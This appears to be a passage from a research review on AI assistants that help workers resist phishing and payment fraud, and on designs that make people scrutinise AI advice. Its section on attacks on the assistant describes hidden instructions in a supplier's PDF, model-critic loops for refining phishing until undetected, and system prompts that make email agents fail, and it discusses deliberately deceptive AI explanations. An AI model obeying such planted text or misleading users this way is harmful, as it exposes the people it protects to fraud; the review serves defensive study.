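The personalised emails cost about three cents each. The expert did much better but spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails. Czybik and colleagues used small, freely available models on a single graphics card because they assumed criminals would avoid commercial services, so attackers using current models can probably do better than 10%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), fully automated emails and those written by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, against 12% in a control group, although only 101 people took part.

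Ordinary filters offer little protection. When Czybik and colleagues ran their phishing emails through a university's spam filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949.

More information about a target did not always help the attacker. People with the most public information about them clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with over 12% for those with less. When given a lot of material, the models tended to paraphrase and stray from the facts, which made the emails vaguer.

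*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found that personal details make phishing emails more persuasive when they fit the recipient's work. In the study, 180 US workers judged emails written by GPT-4o, which they knew were simulated phishing. When the model was given only where they worked, the workers said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. This rose to 43.0% when it was also given their name, job, responsibilities, a co-worker and a shared project. These are stated intentions, so they don't show how often people would click in a real inbox. Wrong details made emails less convincing, as when one mentioned lesson plans to somebody who doesn't write any.

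Among the responses that did not favour clicking, reporting fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, and deletion rose. This matters because colleagues get no warning when someone deletes an email instead of reporting it.

The participants' comments also suggest that a defender could use the channel a message came through as a clue. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 counted it against the message. One person, for example, would have expected to find a document in Microsoft Teams rather than through an emailed link. A fraudster can easily copy a supplier's tone, but may not know how the firm normally receives new bank details.

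### How little training achieves

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach over eight months with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. A control group saw only an error message when they clicked. Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

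The content of the email made a much bigger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees also had to take an annual security course, but how recently they had completed it had no detectable relationship with how often they clicked.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later than those who did not, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

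Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no overall benefit from training among 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Trained employees clicked phishing links 10.5% of the time and untrained employees 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. There was also some sign that training helped with the hardest emails.

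*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, with the share of employees who fell for a simulated attack dropping from 8.5% to about 4.2% over 12 months of continuous training. That drop alone can't show that the training worked, because the rate would also fall if the later emails were easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, the share of employees who were fooled varied by 29 percentage points depending on the email.

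Training can make workers more likely to fall for phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. It estimates that clicking on a fake email and seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. Perhaps people learned that clicking has no consequences. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect, while pages that marked up the clues in the email made it slightly worse. An assistant's warning might therefore help more by telling the worker what to do next than by listing everything odd about the message.

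### What a protective assistant does

An assistant can give its advice when the worker needs it, about the message on the screen. The clerk's co-pilot might handle the request to change a supplier's bank details as follows:

1. It reads the email in context, along with the attached invoice, the earlier thread and the supplier's record. It notes who the sender claims to be and what the sender wants, which is a payment to a new account by noon.
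2. It compares the message with known patterns of deception. A new account, a deadline and a claim that the finance director has already agreed often appear together in payment fraud.
3. It compares the request with the firm's own procedures. Suppose these require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes an account. The co-pilot finds no record of a call.
4. It warns the clerk before the clerk can approve the payment.
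5. It explains the warning in a sentence or two: "This would change where we pay the supplier, and nobody has confirmed it by phone."
6. It proposes a cheap, independent check by displaying the supplier's number from the firm's own files.

Comparing the request with the firm's procedures is the most valuable of these steps, because a careful fraudster writing from the supplier's own mailbox can avoid the usual signs of fraud but still needs the firm to pay a new account without phoning to confirm the change.

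*PiMRef* (2025) describes a system that helps people spot phishing emails. It identifies whom the sender claims to be, checks that claim against a store of known facts, and highlights the claim and the requested action for the reader. In a very small randomised test with 20 people, those who saw these explanations classified emails more accurately and took about 13.5 seconds less per email. Half of the ten emails were genuine security notices, which the researchers chose because their urgent tone resembles phishing, so participants could not score well by suspecting every email.

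The idea of software that defends people against deception is older than today's assistants. In the late 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded bots for this purpose through a programme called Active Social Engineering Defense. The bots were meant to come between a suspected attacker and the target and try to draw out information that could identify the attacker. The co-pilot described here has the more modest aim of helping the clerk make one decision.

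### Microsoft's trial

Security analysts have to sort through the suspicious emails that employees report, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft makes an AI agent for this job. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested it with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group saw them in random order and had no AI help. An "aware" group saw the AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. A "blind" group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI agent had sorted them.

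The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two for each analyst. The agent appeared to clear one phishing email and flag one harmless email, each with a plausible explanation.

Bono reports that analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute and their accuracy improved by as much as 77%. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of phishing emails that analysts caught with the share of flagged emails that were phishing. The score rose from 0.53 to 0.93.

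Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts look only at the emails it flags. In the trial, the analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the figures from their results on the flagged ones. If the agent instead catches 80% of phishing, is right in 80% of its alarms, and 20% of the emails are malicious, the speed improvement falls from 6.5 times to 3.1 times. With the same error rates, accuracy improves by 48%, entirely from fewer false alarms. The share of phishing emails caught was 70% with the agent and 79% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

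Comparing the aware and blind groups shows that, in the 6.5-times scenario, 83% of the gain in speed came from the agent's sorting, which lets analysts skip the emails it has cleared. The other 17% came from seeing its verdicts and explanations. The trial didn't separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed very little. So for this task, the agent was useful mostly as a filter, and much less as something to reason with.

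### When the agent was wrong

The planted mistakes are the most informative part of the trial.

| Agent's verdict | Wrong judgements by analysts who saw it | Wrong judgements by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Phishing (mistaken) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless (mistaken) | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a phishing email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI (p = 0.001). When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups did about equally badly. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than those without AI. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's word when it flagged an email, which seems right, though they tended to accept its verdict when it cleared one.

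Even so, the agent improved analysts' discernment, mainly by reducing false alarms. Each queue held five phishing emails and 20 harmless ones. When the table's rows are combined in those proportions, analysts with the agent caught about 81% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless emails, compared with about 82% and 36% for analysts without AI. This gives a d′ of about 1.9 with the agent and 1.3 without it. The agent also changed which phishing emails analysts missed, so an attacker who could fool the agent would have a much better chance of fooling the analyst too.

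Bono argues that firms should hide emails from analysts once the agent has cleared them, because analysts mostly agree with the agent about them anyway. This saves a lot of time, but it also means analysts can't catch phishing emails the agent wrongly clears. Analysts who saw the agent's mistaken verdict still caught these emails 54% of the time. A security team could keep some of this protection by having analysts review a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict, since analysts without AI caught 83% of these phishing emails.

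The payments clerk faces the same problem. If a co-pilot wrongly reports "no problems found", it may do more harm than if it raises a false alarm. It would be safer for it to state what it has and hasn't checked, for example: "The account number matches the invoice. Nobody has phoned the supplier."

### Warnings during a scam call

Scammers often work through conversation, which lets them respond to the victim's doubts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, studied a phone scam in South Korea in which the caller poses as a prosecutor investigating a financial crime. Using 571 real cases, they trained small language models to recognise the scam, predict what the caller would say next and explain its purpose. They hope that a person who hears the caller follow the predicted script will go from suspecting a scam to being certain of it.

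They recruited 98 people and analysed results from 90, in three groups of 30. Everyone followed the same simulated call, in audio and text, and rated how suspicious they felt at each of its five stages. One group had no help, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third received the model's predictions at every stage.

| Stage of the call | No help | Single warning | Stepwise help |
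|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller alleges the person is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a recorded investigation | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant only in the last two stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024). Kim and colleagues conclude that stepwise help works better than a single warning, which they say had no significant effect. But they tested the single warning by averaging suspicion over the whole call, including three stages before the warning. In the last two stages, people given the single warning were almost as suspicious as those given stepwise help, and clearly more suspicious than those given no help. A single well-timed warning may therefore provide most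 of the benefit.

As with the alerts in HAT-Lab, everyone in this experiment faced an attack, so it measured how suspicious people were, not how well they could tell a scam from a real call. The same help might have made them equally suspicious of a real prosecutor. Kim and colleagues did test their models on legitimate police calls, and the best one classified 98% of conversations correctly, but that doesn't show how well a person using the model would tell them apart. Participants also knew in advance that the call might be a scam, and a suspicion score doesn't show whether they would have sent money.

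Suspicion was lowest just before the caller asked for financial information. If the same happens in an office, a warning given when a clerk opens an email could wear off before the clerk approves the payment, so the co-pilot should repeat the warning at that point.

The co-pilot could also help by predicting things a fraudster is likely to do and an honest supplier is not. For example, it might warn the clerk that a fraudster will find reasons why the clerk should not phone the number on file, since an honest supplier has little reason to object. It would be less useful to predict a letter from the bank confirming the new account. A fraudster could forge such a letter, but an honest supplier might also send a real one, and the prediction would then lead the clerk to distrust good evidence.

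### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 messages, of which 10 are deceptive. It catches 95% of the deceptive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. This is a good detector, with a d′ of about 3.3.

True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Share of alerts that are right: 9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

About five alerts in six are false because genuine messages outnumber deceptive ones 99 to 1. Catching all ten deceptive messages would raise the share of correct alerts only to 17%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%.

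Deceptive messages are probably even rarer in some organisations. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and its gateway blocks half. Roughly 15,000 malicious emails could still get through, or about one in every 1,000 delivered. At that rate, the same detector would produce about 14,000 true alerts and 750,000 false ones every month. Each of the 23,000 employees would see an average of about 33 alerts a month, and fewer than one would be correct.

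Language models can have false-alarm rates well below 5%. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false alarms. Current models may well do better. But even if all 381 emails had been genuine, a model that wrongly flags 0.8% of genuine emails would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At UC San Diego Health, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 120,000 false alerts a month, and only about one alert in nine would be right.

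Workers who start to dismiss alerts will dismiss some real ones, so their protection will be worse than the detector's 95%. If the detector is very accurate, they may instead assume that anything it doesn't flag is safe, like the analysts who accepted the agent's reassurances, and lose practice at spotting fraud themselves.

One solution is to use the detector where deception is more common, such as on emails that employees have already picked out as suspicious. About 12% of these emails were malicious in Microsoft's trial. At that rate, the detector that catches 95% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones would be right in about 72% of its alerts. An employee who reports a suspicious email instead of deleting it therefore makes the detector more useful and also warns colleagues.

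For the most dangerous requests, such as changes of bank details, a firm can require a phone call every time, whether or not the co-pilot finds anything wrong. If the payments office handles 20 such changes a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take a little over three hours a month. The co-pilot can save time by finding the phone number and recording the result, and the call gives staff a chance to catch a fraud that the co-pilot misses.

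### Attacks on the assistant itself

An attacker can also deceive an assistant that reads outside mail. The white text hidden in the supplier's PDF, for example, compromises the assistant that was meant to protect the clerk. An attacker can also write an email that the model misjudges, without hiding any instructions in it. *AgentPhishing* (2026) benchmarks how email agents cope with attackers who adapt to them.

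Attackers can practise on a language model in private. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which one language model wrote a phishing email and another criticised it, repeatedly, until the second model no longer flagged it as suspicious. A fraudster who knows which model a firm uses could test emails on that model before sending any. Testing them on a particular clerk is much harder, because the clerk might report any failed attempt.

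The deployer's settings also affect how easy the assistant is to fool. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested how a deployer's standing instructions to an email agent change its response to phishing. With instructions optimised to make them fail, agents fell for more than 97% of attacks. In the simulations of human behaviour that the paper cites, people fell for roughly 9% to 20%. The 97% is a worst case, but a firm could weaken its own agent by accident. For instance, it might instruct the agent to trust mail from known suppliers' addresses to reduce false alarms. A fraudster who had broken into a supplier's mailbox could then easily fool the agent.

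A weakness in a shared co-pilot would affect everyone who relies on it at once. If a fraudulent email has a 10% chance of fooling any one clerk, some clerks will probably notice it and warn the others. But if 50 clerks rely on one co-pilot and the email gets past it, all 50 may see the same reassuring summary.

The firm can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can change. A co-pilot that reads incoming mail should not also be able to edit supplier records or release payments. Otherwise a fraudulent email could trick it into replacing a supplier's phone number with the fraudster's, who would then confirm the new account when a clerk called to check.

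## Does it help if the assistant asks, objects or waits instead of answering?

A firm can restrict what its co-pilot changes, but the clerk still has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have therefore tested designs that give people less of an answer, such as hiding the assistant's view until the person has formed their own, or showing evidence on both sides instead of a recommendation. Some of these designs help people catch an assistant's unintended mistakes, but they usually also slow people down or lead them to ignore good advice. Very few tests have involved deliberate deception.

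### Why explanations are not enough

People often don't examine the explanations that should help them spot bad reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that checking each explanation takes more effort than most people want to make, so they rely on a general impression of the assistant's competence, which improves when it gives any explanation at all. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

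When an AI system gives a wrong answer, adding a false explanation can mislead people more. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,192 people in the US, who each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them the statement was true or false, and they could revise their rating. It also gave some participants a reason. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

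A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Doing well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind gave no detectable protection. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading the explanation.

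Participants were harder to fool when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. Suppose a compromised co-pilot tells the clerk that a new account is genuine because the firm has bought from the supplier since 2015. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the account is genuine, and the clerk can reject the argument without looking anything up. Checking the logic would not help if the co-pilot said "a colleague confirmed the account by phone this morning", which would be a good reason if it were true.

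The explanations came from GPT-3, an early language model, and the researchers filtered out the poor ones. Current models probably need less filtering. The results for headlines are more reliable than those for trivia, because the paper gives "an aeroplane's black box is black" as an example of a true trivia statement. Flight recorders are orange, but the experiment treated an explanation saying so as deceptive.

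### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as using checklists and requiring a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

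Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people from an online work platform. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. Its suggestions were right three times out of four, and the wrong ones missed the main source of carbohydrates on the plate. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

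| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But people who had no AI still did much better on the same questions, so forcing undid a little under half of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

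Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions, which suggests that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that on those questions they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, though this is a rough estimate and the true gap may be smaller. If the estimate is correct, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right, which happened three times as often.

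With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same gain and loss would lower overall accuracy. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did more than about five times as much harm as ignoring right advice. That is surely the case for a change of bank details, where a clerk who ignores a correct "verified" makes an unnecessary phone call, but probably not for sorting routine invoices.

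Answering first can also help people use good advice. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two brain teasers whose obvious answers are wrong. People without AI got 33% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who first had a chance to answer alone got 67%. The last group also sent the chatbot about twice as many prompts. Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest this is because people start to reason when they notice a conflict between their own answer and another one.

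That experiment did not test whether people resist bad advice, because ChatGPT was always right. In the theory that Hussein Keke and colleagues use, people who notice a conflict may consider alternatives or look for reasons to keep their first answer. Experts may be especially prone to the second response. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged a scan first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

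Thinking first may matter more than the delay itself. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. One group had no AI, and another had a chatbot that would draft text from the start. In the third group, Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot acted only as a tutor until the writer's essay contained a position and an argument for it, and would then draft text. A fourth group could get drafts after the same delays as the third, whatever they had done.

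Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support. The Engage-to-Unlock group spent longer writing than the group with immediate drafting but judged the passages faster, so the total time did not differ significantly. The Engage-to-Unlock group also judged faster than the group with matched delays and was better at saying what kind of error a passage contained, but the two groups were about equally good at finding errors, so the benefit was mostly speed. Su and colleagues recruited the matched-delay group separately, so its members may have differed in other ways.

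The time the clerk loses depends on how often the firm imposes the step. A 30-second wait would add 40 minutes a day if it applied to each of 80 daily emails, but ten minutes a month if it applied to 20 monthly changes of bank details.

People may abandon even a considered view. In the Greenfields trial, 60% of analysts who had stated a view gave it up when the agent disagreed, and everyone in the experiment by Danry and colleagues had rated the statement before the AI misled them. Neither experiment randomly assigned some people to commit first and others not to, so committing first may still have helped. Committing first also leaves a record. If the clerk marks a change of account as suspicious and approves it after reading the co-pilot's summary, a manager can see that the clerk read the summary between the two decisions and ask how it affected the second.

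### Asking instead of telling

An explanation can take the form of a question that leaves the last step to the user. The co-pilot might ask the clerk, "If someone had broken into the supplier's mailbox, would the intruder's email appear in this thread?" instead of stating that an email thread does not prove who sent a message. The clerk then has to think about the answer and is more likely to notice a gap in the reasoning.

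Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, found that people were better at telling sound logic from unsound when an assistant asked them questions than when it gave ordinary explanations. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, cite this as evidence that such help works only if people take part in the reasoning.

Asking questions is slower than stating the point and depends on the user knowing enough to answer. A clerk who has never heard of mailbox break-ins may decide that the email must be genuine. A question can also steer the user towards a wrong answer. "Would a fraudster know last month's invoice number?" suggests the answer is no, although anyone who could read the supplier's mail would know it. Because the clerk seems to have reached this conclusion alone, they might hold it more firmly than one the co-pilot had stated.

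### Raising objections

Drosos and colleagues, who share Sarkar's view that AI should challenge its users, tested critiques they call provocations. They built a spreadsheet tool that helps people shortlist candidates, such as charities for a grant. The tool suggests criteria and ranks the candidates by them. A box beside each criterion can show a provocation of up to two sentences. One provocation, for a criterion favouring specific proposals, was that a more detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

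In the experiment, 12 people used the tool with provocations and 12 used it without. The researchers concluded from interviews and from what participants said as they worked that the provocations prompted critical thinking, including about the participants' own reasoning. How well a provocation worked depended partly on how urgent and important the task was, whether the user knew the subject, and whether the provocation suggested something to do.

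The measurements were less conclusive. People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median similarity between two people's lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them for charities, and 0.55 and 0.77 for films. With six people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant effect on trust or self-reported reflection. If a larger study confirmed the effect on variety, provocations might help against an honest lean, because people who adopt an assistant's preferences tend to end up with similar lists. Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, favour challenges that draw on the user's own field.

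A devil's advocate argues against whichever option seems to be winning. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), researchers have had a language model argue against an AI recommendation and against the majority in a group. Arguing against the majority could help a junior employee who disagrees with senior colleagues. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior participant thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI.

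Automatic objections have the same weakness as frequent false alerts. If the co-pilot objects to every supplier, the clerk can't tell which objections deserve a phone call.

### Evidence on both sides

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a bigger change, called evaluative AI, in which the assistant does not normally recommend anything. It may rule out unlikely options, but the user chooses which of the rest to explore and sees the evidence for and against each. The aim is for people to rely on the evidence instead of the assistant's recommendation.

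Le and colleagues built a version that measures evidence by how much better one hypothesis explains it than the alternatives do. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose a noon deadline appears in 60% of fraudulent requests to change an account but only 10% of genuine ones. The deadline then multiplies the odds of fraud by 6. If 30% of fraudulent requests and 90% of genuine ones arrive in an existing thread, arriving in one divides the odds by 3. If the two clues are independent, together they double the odds of fraud. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a screen can show each clue as a bar whose length matches the size of its logarithm. A positive logarithm supports the hypothesis of fraud and a negative one counts against it.

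In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The computer model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. In the last column, agreeing with a correct prediction counts as a hit and agreeing with a wrong one counts as a false alarm.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Approximate d′ |
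|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, with evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.3 |
| The same evidence, but no recommendation | 54% | 41% | 0.1 |
| Evidence about all three prices, but no recommendation | 53% | 24% | 0.6 |

Hiding the recommendation without showing the alternatives mostly made people agree with the model less, whether it was right or wrong. When people saw evidence about every option, they were better at agreeing with the model only when it was right. They took about 18 minutes, no longer than the other groups. Part of the improvement may have another cause, because the houses the model got right may have been easier to judge, and nobody judged the houses without AI for comparison.

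*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, and were paid more for better estimates. Their score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the stranger earned more than the median, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People who could open evidence for and against an above-median income scored 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant. People who could open the evidence took about 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for people without AI.

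Several things could explain the conflicting results. The model scored 0.178 by itself, so many of the participants could learn little from it. Kornowicz also put the evidence behind buttons, and only 63% of the people who had them opened both sides every time. An employer who wants people to weigh the evidence should probably display it without requiring a click.

Showing evidence on both sides can also mislead people. For one of the houses used by Le and colleagues, the display favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, but the true price was high. In a follow-up study, every participant who saw the full evidence chose medium. This was an unintentional error by the model, but a manipulator could get the same result by leaving something out. In the payments example, the full evidence doubles the odds of fraud, but removing the deadline from the screen would leave evidence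 that divides them by 3. The remaining lines would all be true, and the layout would still look balanced.

### Several answers instead of one

A simpler way to avoid giving a single recommendation is to list a few possible answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, part of a project on how well people can check AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether a chatbot was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and each with a reason. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

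Overall accuracy hardly changed. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the divided questions. But raters became much less likely to be right where the model was wrong. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7 to 12 points.

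The list was meant to help people recognise when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong. In the lie-detection questions where that answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. Nobody told the raters which answer the model ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the top-ranked answer came with the most convincing reason, or perhaps people tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

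The divided questions failed because they left raters little to contribute. In one set, about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so most raters were reviewing its work.

Raters with help recognised fewer of the unsafe plans (81% with the list and 85% with the divided questions, against 90% without help) and more of the safe ones, as would happen if the help had made them more lenient. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the change, but the pattern is worrying for any firm that keeps a human reviewer to catch what the AI misses. They suggest collecting the person's judgement before showing any advice, and supplying evidence without a verdict, though they tested neither. For the second, they cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search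 results and evidence but not the model's conclusion.

### Watching one's own thinking

The designs so far change the software. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, would rather give people habits they can use with any assistant. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and deciding what to do about it. The researchers worry that over many conversations people gradually ask narrower questions, check less and grow more confident, without noticing the change. They identify four moments when a simple rule could help:

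- Before starting, the user decides what the assistant is for (a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner) and whether a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse.
- During the conversation, a user who quickly feels persuaded asks for the strongest counterargument.
- Over longer use, the user treats rephrasing the same question again and again as a sign to stop or look for alternatives.
- Before acting, the user makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and waits before making a major decision.

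Psychologists recommend phrasing such rules as "if this happens, then I will do that", so that the situation prompts the action. The clerk's rule might be, "If a message changes where we send money, then I phone the number on file before I read the summary."

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer a framework and a research agenda, but have not tested whether the rules work. Some rules seem more promising than others. Feeling persuaded is a poor trigger, since good advice is persuasive too, and asking a compromised assistant for a counterargument might produce a deliberately weak one. A change of bank details is a much better trigger because the clerk can recognise it without having to judge their own state of mind. The clerk also remembers the rule, so someone who gains control of the co-pilot cannot switch it off.

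### Who accepts friction, and who benefits from it?

People may refuse to use an assistant that makes them work. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that in routine decisions users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when they would benefit greatly from them. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives this some support, since people tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the design more. But people rated the forcing designs only slightly lower for preference (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), a difference that could be due to chance. They more clearly found the forcing designs more complex.

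Riva expects professionals to be more patient when the stakes are high. An employer can also make a step compulsory, which a consumer app can't easily do. People then can't skip the step, but they can still complete it without thinking, for instance by typing "looks fine" in the box for their own view. It seems better to require only a few steps, for the decisions that matter most.

Another concern is that friction mainly helps people who already like to think, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing helped participants with more of this trait choose the best overall replacement when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%). The others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups gained almost equally at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for those with more of the trait and from 9% to 26% for the rest.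 So the extra benefit for people who like to think may apply mostly to harder tasks. That would matter if a firm relied on forcing to protect its least attentive staff.

Friction can also make people distrust the model even when it is right. In the house-price experiment, the group that saw evidence without the conclusion rejected 41% of the model's correct predictions. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) predicts that people faced with more friction than they can handle will instead give up and let the machine decide, but this hypothesis has not yet been tested.

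An assistant can adjust how much it asks, objects or waits to suit the user. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that gives reasons against its own answer when the user trusts it a lot, and reasons in favour when the user trusts it too little. Buçinca's group has built a system that asks questions to gauge how much someone relies on it and intervenes more if necessary. Both approaches require an estimate of how trusting the user is, which would be useful to a fraudster.

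Feedback may do more to help people judge when to trust an assistant than having it ask, object or wait. Experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that people learn how reliable an assistant is only if they find out the right answers. The clerk rarely finds out whether a routine approval was correct. Phoning suppliers catches fraud, and each call also shows the clerk whether the co-pilot's verdict was right.

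### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

Most of these experiments used an assistant that was right, or that made the kind of mistakes an ordinary model makes.

| Design | What the tests involved | Tested against deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking first | Simulated recognition errors (Buçinca and colleagues); an assistant that was always right (Hussein Keke and colleagues); errors planted in passages that people read without AI (Su and colleagues) | Only indirectly, by Danry and colleagues, where everyone answered first |
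| Questions instead of explanations | Sound and unsound logic | Not by an assistant with a hidden aim |
| Provocations and devil's advocates | Choices with no single right answer (Drosos and colleagues); disagreement within groups | No |
| Evidence without a recommendation | A model's own errors (Le and colleagues; Kornowicz) | No, though some evidence was misleading by accident |
| Rules for monitoring one's own thinking | No experiment on the framework as a whole (Lopez-Lopez and colleagues) | No |

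Results from studies of honest errors may not apply to manipulation. Buçinca's simulated AI failed to identify the rice or the bread, a mistake anyone could see by looking at the picture. A manipulator can choose which mistake to make and will prefer one that is hard to see. The nearest thing to a test of friction under attack is the interrupting alert in HAT-Lab. Even with the alert, people were unaware that anything was wrong three-quarters of the time.

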